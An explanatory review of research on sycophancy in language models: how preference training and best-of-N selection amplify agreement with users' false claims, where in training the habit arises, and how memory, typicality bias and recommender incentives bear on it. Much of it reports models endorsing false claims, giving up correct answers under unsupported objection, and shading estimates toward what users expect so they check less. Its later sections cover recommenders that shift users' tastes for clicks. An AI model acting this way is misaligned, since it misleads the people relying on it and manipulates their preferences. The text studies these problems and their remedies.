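Say the base model endorses the founder's false claim 40% of the time and corrects it 60% of the time, endorsement earns 1.0, correction earns 0.5, and β is 2. The weight on endorsement is 0.4 × e^2 = 2.96, and the weight on correction is 0.6 × e^1 = 1.63. Endorsement's share of the total is 2.96/4.59, or about 64%. Other values of β give these results:

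| Optimisation pressure β | Share of answers that endorse the false claim |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (base model) | 40% |
| 0.5 | 46% |
| 1 | 52% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 4 | 83% |

Raters preferred endorsement 62% of the time throughout, but optimisation amplifies this preference by multiplying the model's odds of endorsement by exp(β × gap). With β = 1, that factor equals the raters' odds of preferring endorsement, about 1.65 to 1. With β = 2 it is the square of those odds, and with β = 4 the fourth power. The trained model can therefore agree more often than raters chose agreement.

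The first theorem in the paper covers answers with any mixture of rewards. The change in the expected amount of agreement is

Cov(*A*, exp(β*r*)) / *Z*,

with the covariance taken over the base model's answers. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, so agreement grows exactly when agreeing answers tend to carry larger exponential weights. For yes-or-no agreement, the formula becomes *p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀)/*Z*. Here *p* is the base model's rate of agreement, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the average values of exp(β*r*) among agreeing and correcting answers. In the example, this gives 0.4 × 0.6 × (7.39 − 2.72)/4.59 = 0.24, which is the rise from 40% to 64%.

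The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when the base model endorses the claim about half the time. If it endorsed the founder's claim only 2% of the time, the same rewards and β would raise the rate to about 5%. Training has little agreement to amplify when the base model already gets the arithmetic right reliably. By this account, the risk is greatest on questions that the base model answers inconsistently.

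When β is small, the change is approximately β × Cov(*A*, *r*), and its direction depends only on the mean reward gap. Shapira and colleagues prove that if agreeing answers receive higher rewards on average across the prompts, some amount of weak optimisation will increase agreement. Under strong optimisation, a few exceptional answers can reverse the direction. Suppose endorsements all score 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5% score 3. Endorsements have the higher average, and with β = 1 the endorsement rate rises from 40% to 48%. With β = 2 it falls to 19%, because the exponential puts much more weight on the few high-scoring corrections.

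In these formulas, *A* could equally stand for something other than agreement, such as length, confidence or the familiar wording that typicality bias leads raters to favour. But the proofs assume unlimited comparison data and perfect optimisation, and real training has neither.

### Picking the best of several answers

A company can also use a reward model without changing the language model. In best-of-*N* selection, which Chai used for its companion app, the language model writes *N* answers and the user sees only the one the reward model scores highest.

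Let *U* be the fraction of the base model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. Shapira and colleagues show that selecting the highest-scoring of *N* candidates changes the rate of agreement by *N* × Cov(*A*, *U*^(*N* − 1)). If every endorsement of the founder's claim outscores every correction, the user gets a correction only when all *N* candidates are corrections, which happens with probability 0.6^*N*. Endorsements then reach 64% of displayed answers with two candidates and 87% with four. Only the ranking matters, so a reward gap of 0.01 would have the same effect as a gap of 10, and even a barely measurable lean towards agreement in the reward model can greatly increase agreement if the lean is consistent.

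### How often real reward models favour agreement

To test whether reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting answers by instructing a model either to support the user's stance or to put accuracy first. Publicly available reward models then scored all 128 answers. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The proportion was similar for reward models with 0.4 billion and 7 billion parameters.

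The researchers next sorted the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-*N* selection to answers from a different language model. As *N* grew, sycophantic answers became more common on prompts where agreement had scored higher and less common where correction had. This helps explain the mixed results from Claude 2's reward model, since the same reward model can encourage agreement on one question and discourage it on another. The overall effect therefore depends on which questions people ask and on the size of each gap.

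Part of the measured gap may come from style. The instruction to support the user probably produced more encouraging prose, and reward models may score encouragement highly whether or not it comes with agreement. The researchers did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts were also poor examples of a false belief, such as one in which the user asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue. The commercial reward models behind today's chatbots are often much larger than the ones in this test, so the 30–40% figure is not a reliable estimate for ChatGPT or Claude.

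### When the person who asks also rates

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters favour agreement. A rater may choose the answer that seems kinder to the user, even without sharing the user's belief. Or the rater may share the user's mistaken belief and so think the agreeable answer is correct.

The second reason should be strongest when the person who writes the prompt also rates the replies. The founder believes the profit forecast and so would judge a reply that endorses it to be accurate, whereas a contractor does not start with that belief. The researchers therefore conjecture that training on ratings from the people who wrote the prompts produces more sycophantic models than training on ratings from independent raters.

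This matters even in ordinary systems, because thumbs-up clicks nearly always come from the person who asked. The conjecture would fit the GPT-4o update, which added such clicks to the reward, but that update changed too many things at once to test it. A proper test would collect ratings of the same answers from both askers and independent raters, then train one model on each set. Independent raters would not solve the whole problem, since crowd-workers were persuaded by well-written defences of misconceptions.

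### Penalising agreement

If a reward gap causes the drift, the direct remedy is to close the gap. Shapira and colleagues subtract a penalty λ from the reward whenever the user's claim is false and the answer endorses it. They calculate the smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising above the base model's rate:

λ = (1/β) × ln(*m*₁/*m*₀), or zero if that number is negative.

In the founder's case, λ = ½ × ln(7.39/2.72) = 0.5. Endorsement and correction now both earn 0.5, and the endorsement rate stays at 40%. The researchers prove that, among all models that agree no more than the base model, this one is closest to the model that ordinary training would have produced. In that sense, the penalty keeps as much as possible of what else the training taught. They did not test the penalty themselves, but they cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy in best-of-*N*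 selection by subtracting an agreement score from the reward.

A training penalty for agreement requires a reliable way to detect it. Silent acceptance of a flawed premise is harder to recognise than open praise, and training would favour whatever kinds of agreement went undetected. Developers also need a way to identify which claims are false, because penalising all agreement would discourage correct answers too.

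Even a perfect detector would not improve the objections. "Meal kits never work" and a worked calculation of the $4 loss both count as *A* = 0, so neither incurs the penalty, and their relative frequencies stay as the original reward set them. If raters found the calculation tedious, the model would still tend to write the empty contradiction. The penalty also stops at the base model's 40%, which is a poor standard if the base model is sycophantic.

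Developers can change the comparisons instead of the reward. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) added pairs in which one answer was a rewrite of the other, deliberately biased towards one of five faults, including sycophancy and vagueness. They labelled the biased answer as the worse one. Averaged over the five faults, the reward model then disagreed with the human majority 32.5% of the time, down from 39.4%.

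AI judges can favour sycophantic answers, just as human raters can. Shapira and colleagues take their analysis as support for replacing human feedback with feedback from explicit rules or other models. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, however, people chose the more sycophantic of two matched answers about half the time, as did the reward models. Three general-purpose language models acting as judges, all from 2024 or 2025, chose it about 75–85% of the time. The test used only 100 questions, each of which stated an opinion, but it gives no reason to assume that AI judges will favour sycophantic answers less than people do.

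### Agreement from other stages of training

The mathematics so far takes the base model's 40% as given. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) asked in *Don't Blame The Preferences* how sycophantic a model already is when preference training starts. They used three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers publish a saved copy from each stage of training. Before preference training, each model had gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers to instructions.

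The researchers tested whether each model abandoned correct answers under pressure, whether it agreed with users' opinions, and whether it preserved users' self-image, as the ELEPHANT benchmark defines this. In all nine comparisons, the fine-tuned copy's sycophancy score was at least 92% of the model's score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. OLMo 3's largest rise in agreement with opinions, 11.7 points, came after preference training, in a stage that rewards verifiably correct answers.

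These findings count against the view that human raters are the main source. Human preferences may still have contributed, because larger commercial models that had already gone through preference training wrote many of the example answers used for fine-tuning. The small models could have picked up a tendency to agree from those answers. Yang and colleagues also searched the training data for a pattern of internal activity linked to sycophancy. In all three model families, the pattern was stronger for preferred answers than for rejected ones, as the account by Shapira and colleagues predicts.

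Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) got a very different result for OLMo 3 in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They asked multiple-choice questions that the model could answer, then had the user object in eleven different wordings. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after fine-tuning and 32% of the time after preference training. OLMo 3's developers had used direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model without a separate reward model, making preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones.

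The preference data contained no obvious sycophancy. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and a user corrected a fact in just 11 examples. For about half of the data, no rater had compared the answers. The developers had labelled everything from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as preferred and everything from a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, as rejected. The large model was 22.5 times as likely to give way under pressure. When Blank and colleagues trained a student model on that half alone, it gave way 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when they swapped the labels.

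They repeated the training with fifteen pairs of teacher models. The ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the students' rates (*R*² = 0.76). Filtering out up to 60,000 suspicious examples barely reduced the effect, which suggests that each example contributes a small part of it. Preference training can therefore spread sycophancy even when the labels record only which model was bigger. An agreement detector that checks one answer at a time would find nothing to penalise in such data.

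These studies disagree about the origin of sycophancy partly because they measure different behaviours. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separates deferring to a claim in the question from giving way when the user objects to an answer. It also measures how firmly a model holds its answer. The model starts with some lead, in log-odds, for its own answer over the suggested one, and it switches only if the suggestion reduces that lead to zero or below. A model that rarely switches may therefore be hard to influence, or it may just have started with a large lead.

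The team tested 13 saved copies of models from five families. Every base model, trained only to predict text, already moved towards an answer suggested in the question, and moved further when the suggestion came from a professor than from a stranger known to be unreliable. Some of this shift had little to do with deference, since mentioning an option without endorsing it produced between half and all of the shift that a professor's suggestion did. Later training mostly preserved the models' ranking of sources and made the models much firmer in their answers.

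The models' tendency to give way in conversation appeared later in training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers. The released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had held loosely, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. They adopted an alternative answer in 12–52% of cases when the user named it in the question, and in 61–100% when the same sentence came as a reply to their answer. Yao and colleagues call this behaviour compliance, because an objection without evidence should not affect a firmly held answer so much.

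This distinction resolves only part of the conflict. Yang and colleagues found that base models gave way under pressure even more than fine-tuned ones. Their simulated users escalated to invented justifications and citations, and a judge graded the models' free-form replies, whereas Yao and colleagues used one plain objection and recorded a single-letter answer. All three studies relied mainly on models with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters. For models of that size, the results make it hard to attribute the habit to any one stage of training, and they show that a penalty during preference training can come after much of the habit has formed.

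### Sycophancy without a reward for agreeing

*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) uses an economic model to prove that a company could have a reason to make its chatbot agreeable even if agreement earned nothing. The company in the model cares only about looking reliable. It advertises its chatbot's accuracy on, say, mathematics. A user with a question about business can't tell whether the chatbot is equally good at that, and judges partly by the answer.

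Suppose the founder asks for a subscriber forecast, and 10,000 is the reasonable expectation beforehand. The chatbot combines this expectation with noisy evidence to form an estimate. An accurate source gives more weight to the evidence, so its estimates are spread widely around 10,000. A weaker source's estimates stay closer to 10,000 because its evidence is less informative. Through training, the company decides in advance how the chatbot will turn its estimates into reports. The company wants the user to be as confident as possible that the chatbot is as accurate as advertised.

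If the founder never checks a forecast, the weak chatbot should exaggerate, because answers too close to the expected one would reveal that it is weak. In an example from Cheng and Reshidi, the chatbot gives its evidence a weight of 0.3, while a source as good as advertised would use 0.97. Without checks, the chatbot's best policy is to multiply every departure from the expected answer by √(0.97/0.3), or about 1.80. If the expected answer is 10,000 subscribers, an honest estimate of 8,000 becomes a report of about 6,400. If the founder checks a quarter of all answers, regardless of what they say, the factor falls to 1.19 and the report is about 7,600. Even if the founder checks every answer, the factor is still 1.06.

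But people often accept an answer they expected and check one that surprises them. The founder might accept a forecast of 9,800 but ask an accountant about one of 5,000. On average, a check hurts the weak chatbot even when it reports honestly, because its estimates tend to be further from the truth than those of an accurate source. People check reports near 10,000 less often, so the company has a reason to move the chatbot's answers towards that number.

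The best policy balances this against two other drawbacks. A chatbot that always reports 10,000 looks uninformed, and a distorted answer does worse when someone checks it. In the worked example, the chance of a check rises from zero for the expected answer towards 25% for very surprising ones. The chatbot then shifts about 85% of its estimates towards the user's expectation and exaggerates only the most extreme. Agreement itself earns no reward, and the company benefits only because the founder looks less closely.

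The theory also predicts that sycophancy varies by subject. It disappears as the chatbot's real accuracy approaches the advertised level, and also when the chatbot knows almost nothing, because the chatbot must then exaggerate to seem informed. Raising the advertised accuracy makes sycophancy more widespread, since users hold the chatbot to a higher standard when they check.

These results are proofs about incentives, and Cheng and Reshidi present no evidence that any company trains its chatbot this way. They assume that the user knows the reporting policy and that the user's expectation is correct on average. The second assumption fails for a founder with a mistaken forecast. In their model, sycophancy means shading an estimate and doesn't include praise or comfort. Still, the result means that a developer who removed every reward for agreement but kept rewarding apparent reliability could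 end up with an agreeable chatbot, as long as users mainly checked the answers they disliked.

### Memory and user profiles

A chatbot can also become more agreeable after training. Many products now save past conversations or a short profile of the user and add them to the model's input. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of this added context using real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students used a chatbot built on GPT 4.1 Mini for their ordinary questions, sending an average of 90 each. The researchers then gave these histories to five models and asked them for advice on personal conflicts posted to the Reddit forum used in ELEPHANT. An automatic judge recorded whether each reply suggested that the person asking had done anything wrong.

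A profile distilled from the user's history increased agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, compared with the same models given no history. Llama 4 Scout did not change significantly with a profile but became 25% more agreeable when given the full conversation. A synthetic history containing nothing about the user also increased agreement, by 15% for Llama and 9% for Gemini, so part of the effect may come from a long input, whatever it contains.

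Jain and colleagues also tested whether two of the models slanted political explanations towards the user's views, as rated by the participants. The slant increased by roughly 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale, but only when the model could infer those views from the conversation. The models apparently do not need such information to take a user's side in a quarrel.

The experiment changed only the input, so differences in training can't explain why the same model agreed more when given a profile. Training may still have taught the models to agree more when they have a profile, for instance by rewarding replies that seemed personal. In the notation above, a profile changes the prompt *x*, which changes the probability that the model will agree.

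MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, a news article about the study, reports that the team suggested models that pick out the relevant details from memory, warnings on excessively agreeable replies, and controls that let users limit personalisation in long conversations. The researchers did not test these ideas. GPT 5.1, the fifth model, received the same conversations and profiles and showed no significant change in agreement. With 38 participants, a small effect could have gone unnoticed, but the result suggests that a chatbot can remember its users without taking their side more often.

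## How a taste for the familiar reduces variety

A chatbot that has learned to agree gives different answers to people with different beliefs. Raters also have a typicality bias, which pushes everyone's answers in the same direction. When two answers are equally good, raters tend to choose the one that reads more like text they have seen before. If a thousand founders with different opinions ask for a meal-kit slogan, this bias favours the same few slogans for all of them.

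### How strongly raters prefer familiar text

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) connects this bias with older findings in psychology that people come to like things they have seen often, and that text seems truer and better to them when it is easy to read. The researchers measured how typical an answer is by the probability that a base model assigns to it, which is high for conventional text and low for odd text.

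They then used a public dataset, HelpSteer, whose raters had scored answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, the more typical answer tended to score higher for helpfulness. When an answer's lead in average log-probability grew by one standard deviation, its odds of being rated more helpful rose by a factor of 1.42 or 1.47, depending on which of two base models supplied the probabilities. When the lead went from one standard deviation below average to one above, the chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points.

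Two equally correct answers can still differ in quality. Raters may have preferred the more conventional answer because it was clearer or better organised, which would be a good reason. In a second test, five other base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs from four datasets. The researchers did not match those pairs for quality at all, and GPT-4 rather than people labelled one of the datasets.

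### Why the commonest answer gains

To see what training does with this bias, *Verbalized Sampling* splits the reward into two parts:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = *r*_true(*x*, *y*) + α × log *p*(*y*).

Here *r*_true is how good the answer really is, *p*(*y*) is its probability under the base model, and α is the strength of the typicality bias. Optimisation multiplies each answer's base probability by exp(β*r*), as it did with the reward for agreement. Since exp(β × α × log *p*) is just *p* raised to the power αβ, the result is

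new probability of *y* = *p*(*y*)^(1 + αβ) × exp(β × *r*_true(*x*, *y*)) / *Z*.

(Zhang and colleagues use the reciprocal of this β, which measures the strength of the pull back to the base model, so they write the power as 1 + α/β.) Without typicality bias, α is zero and the power is 1. Any positive bias raises the power above 1, which makes the ratios between the answers' probabilities more extreme. If one answer was twice as likely as another, a power of 2 makes it four times as likely.

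Suppose the founder asks for one way to find the first customers, and there are three equally good ideas. The base model suggests online adverts 50% of the time, leaflets 30% and a market stall 20%. With αβ = 1, the power is two, and squaring the probabilities gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing these by their total, 0.38, gives new probabilities of about 66%, 24% and 11%.

| Power | Adverts | Leaflets | Market stall | Chance that two founders get the same suggestion |
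| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no typicality bias) | 50% | 30% | 20% | 38% |
| 2 | 66% | 24% | 11% | 50% |
| 4 | 87% | 11% | 2% | 76% |

Adverts become more common although they are no better than the other ideas. A better idea can still overtake them, but raters' typicality bias increases the lead it needs. With α and β both equal to 1, the market stall needs a lead of 1.83 in true reward to become as common as adverts, compared with 0.92 without the bias.

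The derivation establishes the direction of the effect more firmly than its size. The HelpSteer analysis used each answer's average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. A bias that acts on the average adds less to the power as answers get longer, so the measured values of α, 0.57 and 0.65, can't go directly into the formula.

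### Variety within one model

Researchers use the term "mode collapse" when a model keeps giving the same few answers although many others would do. Zhang and colleagues describe a model that was asked five separate times for a joke about coffee and told the same one each time, about a coffee that got mugged. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that on prompts that called for an even random choice, more than 94% of calls produced the same option.

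A model may be able to describe a range of answers that it does not produce when asked for one at a time. Verbalized sampling relies on this by having the user ask for, say, five jokes and the probability of each. Across several models from 2024 and 2025, this raised average diversity scores from 11 to 22 for poems, from 22 to 35 for stories and from 30 to 63 for jokes, where 100 would mean no similarity. An AI judge's quality scores fell slightly, with the largest drop for stories, from 59.3 to 56.5. For jokes, most of the gain came from asking for several at once, since a plain request for five jokes already scored 59. Much of the base model's variety evidently survives training, even if an ordinary request doesn't bring it out.

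In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) collected 44,782 stories from 20 models. Without special instructions, two characters picked at random from one model's stories shared a first name 7.3% of the time on average, as often as if the model had chosen from about 14 equally common names. Banning the most common names shifted much of the repetition to other names. The researchers cut the rate to 0.4% by having the model propose several sets of names and then favouring those that had appeared least often.

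Typicality bias is probably not the only cause of this repetition. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through training and had every saved copy write short stories. They measured how predictable each story was to the base model of the other family. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo-2's stories were 9% less surprising per token than those of its base model, and Zephyr's were 25% less. After preference training, the drops were 7% and 24%, so this stage did not add to them. It did make the stories more predictable to each family's own final model, so its effect depends on which model is used to measure predictability. As with sycophancy, the example answers used for fine-tuning could also have passed on raters' tastes.

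The same saved copies also judged pairs of stories. If training had passed on a taste for the familiar, the trained copies should have picked the more predictable story more often than the base models did. When they were asked which story was better, no trained copy's preference for the predictable story grew by even one percentage point, although ten writing prompts are too few to rule out an increase of about five points on the most unequal pairs. Asking which story was more creative worked badly, and one Zephyr copy chose a story with its words scrambled over the original 87% of the time.

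### Models that vary too much

Some models have the opposite problem and vary more than people do. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, calculate the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match, as in the last column of the table above, and divide the model's figure by the figure for people. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people do, and a ratio below 1 means it varies more than they do.

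The researchers tested four small models trained to follow instructions, two Gemma and two Qwen. When the models answered opinion surveys as people from particular demographic groups, three had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was close to 1. The researchers then compared the structure of computer programs, using average similarity because exact matches are too rare. Both Gemma models were again too uniform, but both Qwen models varied more than human programmers, with the lowest ratio at 0.74. Some of that extra variety may have come from mistakes, because the human programs were all accepted solutions, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python.

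Further fine-tuning on human answers moved the models towards the human level, whether they started above or below it. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, all four models had median ratios within 10% of 1 on all three surveys. However, a little fine-tuning could move a model further from the human level. The Qwen model that started near 1 rose to 2.22 on one survey before it came back down.

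Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two matching probabilities can't exceed the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the human distribution to the model's. A model that imitates people closely enough must therefore reproduce their variety. A model trained on too little data can be either too varied or too uniform. When the researchers trained small models from scratch on an artificial language, those trained on the fewest examples were too varied, and most of those trained on more were too uniform.

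These results count against the idea that language models are uniform by nature. The theorem assumes that the model learns to imitate human answers, whereas preference training teaches it to produce what raters reward, so the results don't refute the argument about typicality bias. If raters favour typical text, more ratings will teach the model that preference more accurately.

### Variety across models

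A founder who finds one chatbot's idea stale can try another. If one model always suggests adverts and another always suggests leaflets, the founder gets two ideas by asking both, even though neither model varies its own suggestions. If both always suggest adverts, asking the second model adds no new idea.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that the overused names depend on the model and the language, so a writer who switches models will at least get different names. They also cite studies in which models from different companies converged on similar answers to open-ended questions and overused the same phrases. The formula for typicality bias offers one possible explanation. Base models that learned from much the same text will often have the same most common answer, and a power above 1 in the formula makes each model favour that answer more.

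### When people write with AI

Variety across users depends on what people do with a model's suggestions. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to each write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group wrote alone, a second could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered AI.

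Stories by writers with access to five AI-generated ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which included how publishable the story seemed, than stories by people working alone. Writers who had scored low on a separate creativity test gained the most. But access to AI also made the stories more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the average of the others in its group rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 with five. These increases are small on the full scale, but they equal 10.7% and 8.9% of the 8.1-point range in similarity scores among stories by unaided writers.

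GPT-4 gave each writer an idea that was probably new to them, but it gave the other writers similar ideas. The writers weren't conforming, since nobody expected them to use the AI's idea. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer is better off using AI but readers as a group get a narrower range of stories. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, they and their co-authors report the same pattern across several of their studies.

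*Generative AI and Creativity*, a 2025 meta-analysis, combined six comparisons of the variety of people's ideas with and without AI. AI help reduced variety by an average of 0.86 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 1.33). The effect remained when any one comparison was left out, but its size varied so much between comparisons that the average is a poor guide to any particular task. The loss may also affect style more than substance. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes Sourati and colleagues' analysis of 880,000 texts, in which language models preserved the core content but made the writing more uniform.

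Many of these experiments gave people little reason to be original and only one way to use the AI. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, changed both in two randomised trials. In one, 200 people wrote short stories, and in the other, 400 wrote pitches for a digital camera. Half of each group had an assistant based on GPT-5 mini, which they had to use at least once but could use however they liked. Independently, half could earn a bonus for originality and the other half for technical quality.

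More than 80% of the people with an assistant asked it for at least one complete draft. The drafts were very similar, and the stories often opened with "I woke up", but people edited them and asked for changes. Their final texts were much more varied than the drafts. On most measures, though, they were still less varied than texts by people writing alone. Among people with an assistant, those who could earn the originality bonus wrote more varied texts than those rewarded for quality, but the difference was statistically significant only for the pitches. The originality group kept using the assistant but copied less of its text word for word, and their writing scored somewhat lower for technical quality.

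Only the most original texts won the originality bonus, whereas anyone who met the standard could earn the quality bonus, so competition may explain some of the difference in their effects. Even so, the trials suggest that the loss of variety is not a fixed property of the AI. A founder who needs a pitch to stand out will probably rewrite more of the AI's draft than one who only needs a competent pitch.

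The assistant's design also affects variety. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people's ideas became more varied than the ones they started with when the model asked them questions instead of giving them finished ideas. Suggestions narrowed the range of ideas in one experiment but not in a second, which was about product ideas. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment by varying the plot ideas that writers received, and concluded that this can reduce the loss of variety.

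### Similar texts or longer texts?

Most of these studies measure similarity with embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings should have embeddings that point in similar directions. But the usual similarity score can also rise when texts get longer. Liu and Shu (2026) show this in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* by correcting one of Liu's earlier studies.

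That study had found that conservative commenters on Reddit became more alike after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, while liberal commenters changed far less. Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, which preserved only the pattern of lengths. The random comments reproduced 81% of the contrast between the two groups.

Doshi and Hauser's result holds up against this criticism, though the effect may be smaller. Their AI-assisted stories were 10–17% longer than the others. Liu and Shu reanalysed the stories with three embedding models and found that those by writers offered one AI idea were still more alike than the others, by 0.29 to 0.50 standard deviations on Doshi and Hauser's measure. When they controlled for length in one of the models, the effect was 0.21 and narrowly missed statistical significance.

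One common correction reversed the result. It subtracts the average embedding from every story and rescales what remains to a standard length. Because the AI-assisted stories were already close to the average, the subtraction left mostly noise, which the rescaling amplified. A measure without the rescaling showed the original effect again.

Outside the laboratory, Liu and Shu found no clear convergence after ChatGPT's release. They examined 6.06 million comments from two political forums on Reddit and 575,000 answers from eight Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. On two large technical sites, the convergence score jumped after November 2022 before correcting for length, but answers had also grown longer, and that alone accounted for the jump. Because the data don't identify who wrote with AI, the study can't rule out that AI users became more alike without changing the average for a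 whole forum.

### Once the AI is gone

Whether people keep writing alike after they stop using AI is much less certain. In *Does AI Undermine Human Creativity?*, the Substack writer birolbaskan describes a study, *When ChatGPT Is Gone*, in which students did better on creative tasks while they had ChatGPT. The advantage disappeared when they lost access, but their work remained more alike. According to birolbaskan, the study spread online because of a much stronger claim, that ChatGPT permanently harms people who use it.

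Jo and Raghavan found that people with more experience of AI relied more on its suggestions and wrote more similar texts. This could mean that regular use forms a lasting habit, but the experienced users still had access to the assistant. The researchers also had not assigned experience at random, so people already inclined to accept suggestions may have used AI more.

The experiments on writing and ideas also do not show whether people's opinions become more alike. Two founders can submit nearly identical pitches and still disagree about whether the business will work. To detect a lasting change in opinion, researchers would have to assign AI use at random, take the AI away, and some weeks later ask people privately what they think.

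## When changing the user pays better than serving the user

The formulas for agreement and typicality bias treat people's tastes as fixed and describe how a system adapts to them. But a system that collects reward from the same person for weeks can also increase that reward by changing their tastes.

Suppose a video feed earns one point per click. A user who likes documentaries clicks 0.6 times a day. If the feed switches to celebrity gossip, the user clicks 0.3 times a day for three days, then comes to like gossip and clicks 0.9 times a day from then on.

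| Days counted | Clicks if the feed leaves the taste alone | Clicks if the feed shifts it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| 30 | 18.0 | 25.2 |

Leaving the user alone yields more clicks over three days, shifting the user's taste yields more over ten, and the two tie at six. More generally, suppose the present taste yields *a* clicks a day, the new one yields *b*, and the shift takes *k* days at *c* clicks a day. If *b* is larger than *a*, shifting yields more clicks over any period longer than *k*(*b* − *c*)/(*b* − *a*) days, which here is 3 × 0.6/0.3 = 6. Many learning systems have no fixed end date and discount later rewards, multiplying a click's value by some number γ for each day of delay. In this example, shifting then has the higher total value if γ³ is greater than ½, or γ is above about 0.79.

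An algorithm can change users' tastes without anyone planning to manipulate them. If it tries different feeds on many users and keeps whichever earns the most clicks over ten days, it will settle on gossip. Clicks don't measure whether users are glad their tastes changed. However, if more than about 19% of users quit after the three dull days, the ten-day advantage disappears.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that real platforms work this way. He writes in *Human Compatible* that the way to maximise clicks is to change users' preferences "so that they become more predictable" (quoted in Freitas-Groff, 2021, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*). If a feed can predict what someone will click, it can show them more of it. Researchers have studied this possibility in theory and simulation, and have separately run experiments on real feeds.

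### Incentives that ordinary training hides

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) consider a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can improve its score by making better predictions, or by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict. For example, it might change what users like or drive away those who are hard to predict. This second route is a case of auto-induced distributional shift, the paper's term for any change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs.

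In their terminology, an incentive is present whenever some behaviour would raise the score. It is revealed if a learner with unlimited capacity and training would pick up that behaviour, and hidden if the learner would not. The gossip feed has an incentive to shift tastes in either case, but the incentive is hidden when the algorithm learns only from the current day's clicks, because it never connects the three dull days with the later gains.

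The researchers built a small game to test when such an incentive stays hidden. In each round, a program either cooperates or defects. If it cooperates, it loses half a point immediately and gains a full point in the next round. The researchers set the program to count only points from the current round, so it should always defect, and with ordinary training it nearly always did.

They then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. A copy that always cooperates scores 0 per round and one that always defects scores −½, so cooperators survived and spread. Each copy was still trained only on its score in the current round, but selection between copies revealed the incentive, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. A company that keeps whichever version of its product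 brings the most people back may be selecting in a similar way, even if it trained each version only on reactions to single replies.

Short-sighted training sometimes failed even without such selection. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, kept cooperating in three of five runs because its successive actions tended to match and it credited cooperation with points that earlier cooperation had earned.

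In a simulated news service, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner than ordinary training did, but it also changed readers' interests faster and more. This extra change appeared only once accuracy passed 60%. Krueger and colleagues had programmed the readers to grow more interested in whatever topic the service put on top. The simulation therefore shows that the choice of training method affects how much a recommender changes its users, but not that real readers are so easy to change.

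The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the programs through separate copies of the environment, so that each program's investment benefits the next one. This brought cooperation in the game close to the level under ordinary training, but it did not work well in the news service.

### Predicting and penalising changes in taste

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose that companies estimate how a recommender will change users' preferences before they release it. They represent a user's preferences as a list of numbers *u* and an item as a list *x*, and take the user's engagement with the item to be *u*·*x*, which is large when the two match. A model trained on records of what users saw and chose learns how preferences change over time. The company can use this model to simulate how preferences would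 change under a recommender that nobody has used yet.

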